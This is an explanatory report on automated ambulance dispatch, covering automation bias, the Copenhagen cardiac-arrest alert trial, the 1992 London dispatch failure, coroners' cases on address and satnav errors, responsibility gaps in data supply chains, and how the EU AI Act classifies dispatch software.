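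*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer model of an operator. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, so the interruption itself probably matters. Dispatchers could choose ambulances using only the map and the radio for an hour on quiet nights, though patients in that hour might wait slightly longer.

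### Ignoring advice that is right

Dispatchers can also trust a machine too little. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. The software had recognised 84.1% of arrests on recorded calls. On live calls, it recognised 85.0%, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether machine-learning alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer randomly assigned each alert to appear on the dispatcher's screen or only in a log. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

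The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so the trial doesn't show that the alerts were useless. It was also too small to settle whether they helped. The researchers planned it to detect a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

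Still, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on the screen. They had some reason to be sceptical, because more than four in five alerts were false. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no reasons for its alerts. Blomberg and colleagues recommend fewer false alerts and regret not giving the dispatchers more training. Reducing false alerts looks like the better remedy, because a dispatcher who learned to obey the existing alerts would have been wrong most of the time.

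The trial provides little evidence about automation bias because the researchers analysed only confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. This excluded false alerts that dispatchers might have believed. Researchers testing dispatch forecasts would have to count how often dispatchers ignore good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice.

The result did little to reduce enthusiasm for such software. In 2023, EENA still cited Copenhagen research indicating that it could reduce undetected cardiac arrests by 40% and raise survival to 20%, but did not mention the trial.

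### London, October 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service took away most of its dispatchers' means of correcting the software. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a plan to go from paper to almost complete automation in one step. The software would propose an ambulance for most calls and the call-taker would send it, leaving only the most complex cases to specialist staff. The plan required near-perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability. The inquiry team noted that regular attempts to "question or second guess the system" would make it work less well.

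In the months before 26 October, staff had used the software alongside paper copies and overridden its choices where necessary. At 07:00 that day, managers removed the paper, rearranged the control room and separated the staff who allocated ambulances from the radio operators. From then on, staff were to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. The software worked the same way before and after the change, which suggests that the staff's corrections had kept its errors under control.

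The errors began when crews under pressure forgot to press the button that reported their status, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Radio black spots blocked other reports. The software then sent two ambulances to one patient, or did not send the nearest one because its recorded location was wrong.

Each of these errors made others more likely. Duplicate dispatches left fewer ambulances for other patients, and the software took longer to search as the remaining ambulances got further away. Its warnings about inconsistent data generated more warnings when nobody dealt with them, until they scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People who were still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes. Yet the service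 carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that month.

Managers had also told crews to keep voice radio to a minimum. More of the computer's messages got through as a result, but dispatchers lost their best independent source of information, and they and the crews could no longer sort out wrong allocations by talking to each other.

The service went back to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer locked up. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks none remained. The backup server didn't take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were now using. Staff checked the voice tapes for lost calls and went back to paper. The night was quiet, so there was little disruption.

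Many accounts of these events say that they caused deaths. Publicity at the time mentioned up to 20, and a trade union claimed that the system had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry team replied that only a coroner's court could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not found the service to blame in any of them. Middlesex University's catalogue of software failures nevertheless lists "Loss of life" as the effect. The delays did cause distress, which the inquiry team recorded, but the coroners' findings neither establish that the delays caused a death nor rule it out.

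The inquiry team still supported computer-aided dispatch but recommended introducing it in stages. The system would first provide reliable locations and later suggest ambulances to human allocators. Call-takers would send ambulances themselves only once everyone had full confidence in the suggestions, and only if the suggested ambulance was, for example, within ten minutes of the patient.

### Working without the software

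A fallback that works on an ordinary day can still fail when it matters most. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) shows this with two episodes in the same year. Just after midnight on 1 January, the dispatch software became unusably slow because an upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped a database from emptying its recycle bin. Staff switched to paper forms, which they had regularly trained to use.

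Staff using the manual system couldn't keep up with the calls. The service normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and six, about one every 30 seconds. On New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500, about one every nine seconds. Staff concentrated on the sickest patients, and other emergency services answered 494 of the calls. One patient died after a wait that the manual system may have lengthened. Before the coroner's inquest, the service declined to comment on what difference the delay had made.

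In April, the service switched the software off overnight for planned maintenance. The upgrade failed, so staff kept working on paper until 13:30, with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances.

A service has to know how many calls an hour its staff can handle on paper if the computers fail, and decide in advance which patients will wait or go elsewhere above that number. Staff also need a current record of ambulances and waiting patients, which a printout every few minutes could provide. The control room then depends on crews to report their locations, so crews have to practise too. London Ambulance Service adopted cards listing the details each form must contain, and began linking forms to computer records by number. This should shorten the return to normal, which took another four hours on New Year's Day after the software was working again.

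Real failures are too rare to give dispatchers enough practice. The service had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, or two for each of its five shifts if they were spread evenly. It planned an exercise for every shift in 2017, but its regular maintenance plan averaged 2.5 sessions a year, enough to reach each shift once every two years. That is too long a gap if dispatchers lose skills as quickly as the Polish doctors seem to have.

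Rehearsing at midnight on New Year's Eve would endanger patients. Staff can learn the routine through planned switch-offs at quiet times, which NHS England recommended before big events. A simulation can then test them with a call every nine seconds.

When only the travel-time forecast fails, everything on the screen may look normal. The dispatcher on duty therefore needs the authority to switch to fixed districts without waiting for a manager, for instance when several ambulances in the same hour arrive after the end of their prediction intervals.

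### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a person to supervise the software can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what is required. One practical reason he gave in February 2025 is that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

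Green argues that an ineffective oversight rule does harm because it reassures officials and the public. An agency can then adopt flawed software that it would otherwise have had to defend, and the operator may be blamed for the results. He would instead make the agency justify the software before adopting it, with evidence that people can do the checking it plans for them, and submit that case to public review. By this standard, a dispatcher's final say counts as a safeguard only once the control room has shown that its dispatchers catch the software's errors.

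Dispatchers and crews often have information the software lacks. London provides some evidence for this. After the failure of 26 and 27 October, staff still took calls on the computer, but they contacted the station nearest the patient to find the best ambulance. The inquiry team found that this worked reasonably well for a week, until the computer crashed. Extra call-takers had joined by then, so local knowledge doesn't fully explain the result.

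The London example only partly answers Green, because the staff that week chose the ambulances themselves and used the computer for addresses and messages, rather than approving the software's choices. His objection is strongest when a dispatcher has two seconds to accept a recommendation and no other information, and much weaker when a station officer knows that the road outside is flooded. A control room that relies on human oversight should be able to name what its dispatchers know that the forecast leaves out, and check whether their overrides help.

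### Counting good and bad overrides

For each call, the control room can log the forecast for every available ambulance, the recommendation, the dispatcher's choice and the reason for it, how long the decision took, and when the ambulance arrived. The number of overrides means little by itself, since dispatchers might accept every recommendation because the software is excellent or because they have stopped checking it.

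Arrival times are hard to interpret when a dispatcher overrides the software. Suppose the software recommends ambulance A, with a forecast of 11 minutes, and the dispatcher sends B, which takes 13. The override appears to have lost two minutes. But if a bridge on A's route was closed and the detour would have made the trip 20 minutes, the override saved seven. Comparing B's arrival time with A's forecast is valid only if the rejected forecast was correct. Comparing calls where dispatchers overrode the software with calls where they followed it is also unreliable, because dispatchers probably intervene more often on difficult nights.

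A design like the Copenhagen trial's could avoid this problem. In that trial, a computer decided at random which alerts to show and logged the hidden ones too. A dispatch service could ask dispatchers to record each override, then let a computer decide at random whether to follow the dispatcher or the software. If travel times varied as much as they do in Skåne, detecting an average difference of two minutes would take about 190 overrides in each group. If dispatchers overruled the software on 2% of Skåne's roughly 10,400 trips a year, the trial would last nearly two years.

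Such a trial could include only overrides based on general judgment, because no one should send an ambulance towards a bridge that the dispatcher knows is closed. When an override is based on a specific fact like that, the service can check afterwards whether it was true. Satellite tracks from other ambulances on the same roads can help, as can calls to which the service sent two ambulances. Dispatchers should see the results, because otherwise they never learn what would have happened to the ambulance they turned down.

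Simulated calls can measure h and f directly. Suppose 20 of 200 recommendations are deliberately wrong, and a dispatcher overrules 12 of those and 27 of the 180 correct ones. Then h is 60% and f is 15%. Their ratio is 4, below the 5.3 needed for overruling to help in the Hong Kong replays, so the share of patients who get the slower ambulance would rise from 16% to 19%. The real figure could be worse, because people who know they are being tested probably look harder for mistakes than they would at the end of a night shift.

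## Who answers when many suppliers feed one output

At 06:17 on 24 February 2025, Darryl Johnson, 52, called for an ambulance because he was struggling to breathe and felt faint. He correctly gave his address as 27b Market Square in Potton, Bedfordshire. Just under an hour later, a crew set off for 27a instead, because the call handler had relied on an address database that did not contain 27b. When nobody answered the door, the crew asked the fire service to force entry, found the place empty and closed the call. Johnson's co-workers found him dead at home that evening. He had died from an untreated blood clot in the lungs.

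The senior coroner, Emma Whitting, wrote in *Darryl Johnson* (2026) that Johnson might still have been alive if the ambulance crew had gone to the right door, but it remained unclear whether he would have survived. She sent her report to Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, which supplies the address and map data for the ambulance service's dispatch software. A coroner in England and Wales who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to someone who can act. The recipient then has 56 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

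The fault in the Johnson case was in an address record, so even a perfect traffic forecast would have sent the crew to the wrong door. But traffic forecasts also reach the control room through a series of organisations, and the case shows in unusual detail what each organisation in such a series knew.

### What each body knew about 27b

Whitting asked why the database still lacked the address of a man who had owned his home and paid council tax on it for over 11 years. Ordnance Survey (2026) replied in May, after an investigation that found several incompatible descriptions of the properties at number 27.

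| Body | What it had on record |
|---|---|
| Royal Mail | 27B, since 2013 |
| Valuation Office Agency, which values homes for council tax | 27A and "Flat at 27" |
| Central Bedfordshire Council, council tax records | 27A and "The Cottage, 27 Market Square" |
| Central Bedfordshire Council, official address register | 27A only |
| HM Land Registry | "Land to the South of 27 Market Square" |
| Ordnance Survey, in the products the ambulance service used | No 27B |

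Johnson may have been paying his council tax under one of the other names, though nobody has confirmed this.

Royal Mail had the address and passed its list to GeoPlace, an organisation associated with Ordnance Survey that compares address data from different sources. GeoPlace noticed that the council's register contained no 27B and asked the council to investigate, but the council did not. Ordnance Survey then left the address out, because its products at the time included only addresses that matched the council's register. The rule was defensible, since councils have the legal duty to name streets and number buildings, but it left the ambulance service without an address that Royal Mail had known for 12 years.

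*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, the council bears considerable responsibility, because it controlled the register and GeoPlace had told it about the discrepancy. GeoPlace knew about the problem but could not correct the register itself. Ordnance Survey controlled the rule that left out unmatched addresses. It had changed that rule by October 2025, five months before the coroner's report, when it released a new product that includes unmatched Royal Mail addresses.

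The ambulance service had the information it needed to catch the mismatch, because its call handler had just heard a man say that he lived at 27b. Software could have compared that address with the one it had found and warned the handler that they differed, whatever the reason.

In her report, Whitting nevertheless asks only Ordnance Survey to act. She copied it to the ambulance service but, as far as the published version shows, not to the council. She raises no concern in it about the hour before the crew set off, or about closing the call when nobody had found the man, who had breathing problems. The inquest may have dealt with both, but either could have affected Johnson as much as the missing address.

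Ordnance Survey can't finish the repair alone either. It plans to analyse unmatched addresses across England and Wales and ask councils to resolve them, and it admits success depends on their cooperation. Even its new product only estimates the position of 27B, placing it at the beginning of Market Square, because nobody has matched the address to a building. A call handler using it would learn that 27B exists but would still have to ask the caller which door it is.

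### How responsibility gets lost

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for the result. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers and named three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

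The barrier about bugs is easy to see in the Johnson case. Whitting accepts that no address database can be fully accurate, since new buildings and changed names take time to appear. This is true, but it doesn't explain why this particular address was missing, or excuse an error that has had 12 years to come to light.

Thompson and Nissenbaum were mostly thinking of people inside an organisation, or a company that built other people's components into its own product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that software now often depends on services that, unlike finished components, other companies continue to run and change after the customer buys them. Each company may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*, and typically nobody controls the whole chain.

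The ambulance service dealt with Ordnance Survey, which got its data through GeoPlace, which depended on the council. So the unanswered query was three steps from the control room. A traffic forecast can involve more steps, starting with the phones of drivers who don't know that an ambulance service relies on their data.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives commercial secrecy as one reason that risks stay hidden. The supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines several products. Johnson's death best fits the last explanation. Royal Mail's list was right about 27B, and Ordnance Survey applied its matching rule as intended. The harm came from combining that rule with an incomplete register and control room staff who trusted the result.

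People also tend to look after only their own part of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes Widder and Nafus's interviews with software engineers and warns that people who answer only for components they directly control may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. In its letter, Ordnance Survey promises action "to the extent of our control and influence". That limit is honest and reasonable, but if every organisation sets the same one, nobody is responsible for the gaps between them.

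Andreas Matthias gave a different explanation in 2004, when he introduced the term "responsibility gap". According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but lack control over a machine that learns. In his view, this makes it difficult to hold them responsible for the machine's behaviour, and society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

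The published account of the Johnson case describes no machine that learned. People wrote the matching rule and could have changed it, yet it was still hard to say who should answer. Traffic models learn from data, so Matthias's argument has some force for them. But an ambulance service would have most of the same trouble deciding who should answer if its supplier used a formula from the 1950s and kept it secret.

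When responsibility is hard to locate, people can end up blaming whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology and the companies behind it. This can easily happen to a dispatcher, who is the last person to handle the decision and often the one with the least power to change the software. Operators may also blame themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which they took a disproportionate share of the blame for failures but shared the credit for successes with the team.

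Whitting did the opposite. She mentioned that the call handler relied on the database, then traced the error to the database's supplier. This was fairer to the handler, but it has its own danger, which *No One to Blame* (2026) calls blame deflection, where an organisation shifts responsibility onto other parties or onto the system itself. An ambulance service that can blame a faulty database may face fewer questions about its own procedures.

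### Blame, explanation and repair

People who ask "Who is responsible?" may be asking for different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved can't explain to those affected what they did and why. In a *public accountability gap*, a public body can't give such an explanation to citizens or to the institutions that supervise it. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means to carry it out.

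A satnav app's spoken directions can conflict with its map display. In November 2023, near Milton Keynes, a driver in a private car entered the wrong slip road onto the A5 and collided with Tracey Haybittle's car. Both women died. The driver appeared to have been following an app's spoken directions. Sean Cummings, the assistant coroner, reported in *Tracey Haybittle* (2024) that commonly used apps displayed the junction correctly but gave spoken commands likely to send drivers down the wrong slip road. Other drivers had made the same mistake, even after the highways authority put up very large "No Entry" signs and others reading "Do Not Use Satnav".

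Cummings wrote to Apple, Google and TomTom. Google (2024) replied that it was "not clear whether Google Maps was involved". Apple (2024) said it had found no error in its data or routes that would have contributed. TomTom (2024) simulated the approach at 30 and 60 mph and found that its instruction came as the driver passed the slip road or afterwards. None of the letters shows which app the driver had used, so no particular company could be blamed.

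All three companies still changed their directions or promised to. Apple received the coroner's reports in late September and planned to introduce new spoken guidance for that junction within about four weeks. Google was preparing a prompt that mentions the overpass. TomTom had moved its instruction to a point after the slip road, but only drivers who install the latest map will hear the change. The companies therefore did much of what active responsibility requires, even though the culpability gap remained.

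This was possible because the problem was at a single junction, which a coroner could describe. If a traffic feed underestimates delays on hundreds of streets for one evening, the supplier has no single location to fix.

In their letters, the suppliers also limit what they answer for. TomTom wrote that "drivers remain responsible for driving", and Google wrote that users must always obey road signs. This is reasonable for private motorists, who can see when a "No Entry" sign contradicts the satnav. But a dispatcher choosing between two ambulances has no similar way to see that one of the forecasts is wrong. A contract that leaves all the risk with the customer is therefore harder to justify for dispatch than for driving. Before an emergency service relies on a commercial feed, it should find out whether the supplier's terms allow emergency use and what the supplier will do after a failure.

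TomTom sent its letter "without prejudice" and reserved its rights. Any company's lawyers would probably advise the same, which is one reason the explanations families receive are often carefully worded.

### An update that nobody announced

Some philosophers think the worry about a responsibility gap is mistaken or overblown. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the responses into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it but see little reason for concern, and those that find it worrying.

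Tigard (2020) belongs to the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny it, for a reason that is easier to apply to dispatch. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who shaped the machine. For them, the main question is whether people built the machine to have a morally acceptable level of risk.

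Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doesn't think anyone needs to regard them as a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That seems too quick, because the meaning of the word "gap" can't settle whether these gaps matter. If an ambulance service explained a death fully, compensated the family and fixed the fault, the family would arguably lose little by having no one to blame.

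An unannounced update is a good test of these views. Suppose a company that sells traffic speeds starts ignoring phones moving at walking pace, because most of them belong to pedestrians. The change improves its speeds on nearly every road. But on one street, cars crawl at walking pace every evening. The filter drops their phones and keeps those of a few motorcycles passing between the queues, so the street looks clear. The control room sends ambulance A down it, which arrives four minutes later than ambulance B would have.

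The dispatcher saw two ordinary numbers and is not to blame. The company knew about the change but not its effect on that street, and its own tests showed an improvement. The service knew about neither the change nor its effect, but it chose a feed that could change overnight.

So the service can answer for that choice, much as the deniers would expect. If it asked for notice of changes, checked the feed regularly and kept a fallback ready, it may have taken an acceptable risk, and the four minutes may be nobody's fault. If it did none of this, it deserves blame even though it knew nothing about the filter. The company also deserves some blame if it knew that ambulances relied on its speed data and didn't warn the service. In each case, either there is a suitable party to blame or nobody was at fault, and the software doesn't prevent us from telling which.

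But the service still can't tell the family why the street looked clear. It can describe its decision to buy the feed, but only the company can describe the filter. The service can stop using the feed, but it can't correct it or warn other customers about a fault it doesn't understand. So the gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility are all real. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related distinction, splitting the traditional idea of a responsibility gap into a problem about knowledge and a problem about control.

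These gaps exist because a contract let the company change the feed without telling anyone, so Tigard is right that the technology didn't create them. This is the more hopeful diagnosis, because people can rewrite a contract.

### Proving that a delay caused a death

People may agree on what went wrong and still be unable to show that it caused a death. In 2012, an inquest considered the death of Corey Seymour, a nine-year-old boy from Bromsgrove who had a severe asthma attack. The ambulance took 24 minutes to arrive, partly because its satnav sent it the wrong way, which added two and a half minutes. The coroner, Geraint Williams, concluded that the outcome would have been the same without that delay, as The Register reported in *Ambulance satnav not to blame for asthma attack boy's death*.

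The timing makes this conclusion plausible. A paramedic reached Corey within five minutes of the call, and his heart stopped two or three minutes later. Without the satnav error, the ambulance would have arrived about 21 and a half minutes after the call, still about 14 minutes after the cardiac arrest. The finding doesn't show that a delay of two and a half minutes would be harmless in other cases, especially for a patient without a paramedic present.

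Other cases are less certain. Elouise Keeling, aged 14, died of an asthma attack in Cambridgeshire after an ambulance went to the wrong address. *Teen dies from asthma attack after ambulance ‘goes to wrong address’*, in the Cambridge Evening News, reports that the East of England Ambulance Service admitted the delay may have contributed to her death. The same service later sent a crew to the wrong door for Johnson.

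In December 2024, Johnathon Taituma waited about an hour and 40 minutes for an ambulance in Auckland. Call-takers had recorded the wrong priority twice, once when he rang and again when his neighbour did, and nobody assigned an ambulance. With the right priority, one would have arrived an estimated five minutes after dispatch. He died from a blocked heart artery. The Otago Daily Times reported in *'Cascade of errors': Man dies during 100-minute wait for ambulance* that the associate coroner could not say what his chances would have been with earlier treatment.

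If a delay that long doesn't settle the question, a one-minute delay almost never will. The survival curve from Amsterdam shows why. For every 1,000 people in cardiac arrest who receive no CPR until the crew arrives, the formula predicts about 80 survivors if CPR starts after eight minutes and about 61 if it starts after nine, so the extra minute means 19 or 20 more deaths.

Now take one of the roughly 939 people who died after the nine-minute wait. The chance that the extra minute made the difference for that person is

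(s(8) − s(9)) / (1 − s(9)) ≈ 2%

As before, s is the chance of survival. Courts and coroners commonly ask whether something more likely than not made a difference, which means a probability above 50%. All 939 families would fail that test, including the 19 or 20 who lost someone because of the delay. Each would have the same 2% chance that the delay made the difference, and no evidence in the formula could tell them apart.

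However late the crew was, the chance that an instant arrival would have saved a patient who died is at most 49%, the formula's figure for immediate CPR. On the Amsterdam figures alone, then, no delay could count as the probable cause of such a death.

Real inquests have evidence about the individual patient as well as averages. A witness may have seen the patient talking, or the heart monitor may have recorded a rhythm that a shock can correct. For patients with such a rhythm, the most favourable of the four survival models starts at a 53% chance of survival. A delay could then just pass the test, but only if it cut that chance below about 6%, which takes well over ten minutes in that model.

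Even a tiny average delay can cause enough total harm to matter. If crews would otherwise have started CPR after eight minutes, the average delay of 5.2 seconds in the Hong Kong replays would mean about three additional deaths among the area's 1,781 cardiac arrests in a decade. This estimate is rough because it comes from simulated trips. But investigators who examined the deaths one at a time would not identify any of the three as caused by the delay.

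A supplier could therefore say truthfully, year after year, that no inquest had traced a death to its forecasts, whether those forecasts were good or bad. Since counting deaths across the whole service would take too long, the service should treat an avoidable delay as a failure that needs to be explained and corrected, even without proof that it caused a death.

### A named owner

The emergency service should name one senior person who is accountable for every step from the call to the choice of ambulance, including the steps that other companies run. The job fits best within the service because only the service sees both the forecast and what happened to the patient, and because it decides whether to use the forecast at all. Suppliers can still be held accountable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes making the other parties accountable too, without reducing the responsibility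 of the organisation that uses the system.

The owner needs the power to switch off a feed, refuse an update and spend money on tests. Without these powers, the service has only shifted blame to a better-paid person who has little control over the system.

Much of an owner's work would be asking routine questions early. An owner at the East of England Ambulance Service might have asked Ordnance Survey which addresses it left out, and how many of them Royal Mail delivered to. The problem was public by about 2018, when an MP told the House of Commons about a man named Andy, who died after paramedics took 30 minutes to reach his newly built home. Another member suggested in the same debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that councils talk to ambulance services and Ordnance Survey at the planning stage.

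### Logs that can identify a supplier

After the A5 crash, three companies had to reply to a coroner because the inquiry had not established which app was in use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that poor records across a supply chain produce a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. A control room can prevent much of this by recording a few more facts with each forecast.

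| What the log stores | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The address the caller gave and the address the software matched | Whether the crew went to the wrong door, and at which step the address changed |
| The edition of the map | Whether a correction already existed that the service had not installed |
| The traffic supplier, its software version and the age of each speed | Whose data made a road look clear, and whether an update had just changed it |
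| The travel time before and after the siren adjustment | Whether the error came from the supplier or from the service itself |

The first row is also the comparison that could have warned Johnson's call handler before the crew left.

The records would need little storage. If a service made 10,400 trips a year, as Skåne's does, and saved 5 kilobytes for each of 20 possible ambulances on every trip, it would fill about one gigabyte a year. The records would contain patients' addresses, so the service would have to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

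Coroners can identify specific flaws in software when they have a record to examine. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, describes two men who died of head injuries after long waits for ambulances, one of nearly eight hours. The coroners' reports pointed out that the call-taking protocol did not consider whether a patient with a bleeding head injury took blood thinners. *Coroner raises concerns about ambulance triage of drug overdose* (Bone, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another coroner, Anne Pember, wanted a triage algorithm to consider how much of a drug a patient had taken as well as which drug. Nobody can check a traffic speed this way if it disappeared a minute after the control room used it.

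The dispatch service should start keeping records before the first call. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, which means recording relevant information throughout the process, beginning with the problem the software is meant to solve. For dispatch, this would include why the service chose a supplier, which risks it accepted and who approved them. After an unannounced update, these facts show whether the service had been careless.

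*Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping changes the work it records. If dispatchers must pick a reason for every override from a menu of six, the log will soon contain those six reasons and little else. It is better to have the software save the technical details automatically and let dispatchers explain the override in a blank text box or a short voice recording.

### Reports that reach other services

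A coroner's letter may fix a problem in one place but not elsewhere. In 2022, after a death involving electrical hazards, a manager at South Central Ambulance Service added a button to the dispatch software that opens the electricity company's map. The *Levi Alleyne Prevention of future deaths report* (2022), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, notes that similar measures were not guaranteed in the rest of England and Wales.

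Ambulance services don't always share even what coroners have told them. *Deaths in the NHS* (2024), an online investigation of coroners' reports, found that 36% of ambulance trusts, including London and East of England, refused to release any information about the reports they had received.

The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, an existing body, could collect incident reports. It describes itself as a private company that is owned by the ambulance trusts of England and Wales and supports and coordinates them (Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, 2026). A useful report would briefly state what the software received, what it recommended, what turned out to be true, and which supplier and version were involved. Reports should include errors that harmed nobody, because those are far more common and no coroner will investigate them. If ten services each saw one strange forecast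 on the same night, they could then discover that they had the same supplier.

One problem with leaving this to the trusts' own company is that its owners may not want embarrassing reports to circulate. Publishing the reports without patients' details would help, as would letting suppliers and coroners submit their own.

### Notice of changes

The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes, number each version, and keep the old version available while the service tests the new one. Urgent corrections need an exception. If a feed shows a collapsed bridge as open, the supplier should correct the feed at once and explain afterwards.

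One ambulance service may be too small to get such terms. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers commonly offer smaller customers standard contracts, and that these customers depend on the provider far more than it depends on them. Services can bargain together instead. *When seconds count* (Patfield, 2024) describes a navigation system that British services already share, which is meant for more than 7,000 ambulances, built on Ordnance Survey data and funded by the health department. Sharing a system lets one mapping error reach thousands of vehicles, but it also gives the buyer some bargaining power.

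The service should also tell the supplier in writing that ambulances depend on the feed. The company that filtered out slow phones could then no longer claim that it had only commuters in mind, and its engineers would have a reason to test the change on the roads that ambulances use.

Announcing a correction does little if nobody acts on it. The Ordnance Survey product that includes 27B came out eight months after Johnson died, and the agency is still encouraging emergency services to adopt it. Each time a supplier announces a correction, the named owner should have to install it by a fixed date or record the reason for waiting.

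## What the law asks of suppliers and emergency services

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists emergency dispatch among its high-risk uses of AI. High-risk systems remain legal, but the company that supplies one (the *provider*) and the organisation that uses it (the *deployer*) take on extra duties. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an American traffic company could have legal duties when a Swedish control room uses its forecasts. Control rooms in London and Hong Kong can't rely on the Act.

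One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's introductory web page *AI Act*, is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a prediction, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Commission's examples are job applications and public benefits, but a family asking why the slower ambulance came faces the same difficulty.

### Which products the Act covers

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or decides who gets them first. In May 2026, the European Commission explained how it reads the list, with examples, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports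 that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early October.

None of the draft's examples for point 5(d) is a travel-time forecast, so applying that point to control-room products takes some interpretation. A provider can also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system does only minor or preparatory work.

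| Product | Does point 5(d) cover it? | Could Article 6(3) exempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assigns the ambulance | Clearly, if it counts as AI | No |
| Travel times shown to dispatchers | Probably, if the supplier sells it for dispatch | Arguable for a bare figure, unlikely for a ranking |
| Route planner in the vehicle | Probably not, if it only guides an ambulance already chosen | Seldom needed; no, if its times help choose the ambulance |
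| General traffic feed | Arguable, depending on how the supplier markets it | Perhaps by itself, but not as a working part of dispatch software |

Software that assigns the ambulance is easy to classify under the Act, provided it counts as AI. The Act defines AI as a system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which not all automated software does. In a footnote about apps that match voters with parties, the European Commission excludes those that only apply fixed scoring rules. Dispatch software that picks an ambulance from a fixed table of distances might be excluded for the same reason, though its mistakes would delay patients just as much. If a trained model supplies the travel times, the exclusion no longer applies, because the Commission assesses connected AI systems as one when their joint output influences a decision.

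Software on the high-risk list stays there even if a dispatcher approves each choice. The European Commission classifies a system by its purpose, which human review of the output doesn't change. One of its high-risk examples is software that analyses emergency calls to help the call-taker recognise life-threatening conditions, much like the software in the Copenhagen trial. The Commission considers human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems, so a supplier can't use it as grounds for avoiding the category.

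### Travel times and the exemption

A human's role can matter indirectly, through the exemption in Article 6(3). This exemption covers AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. A company that sells travel times to control rooms would probably claim that its system only prepares for the dispatcher's decision.

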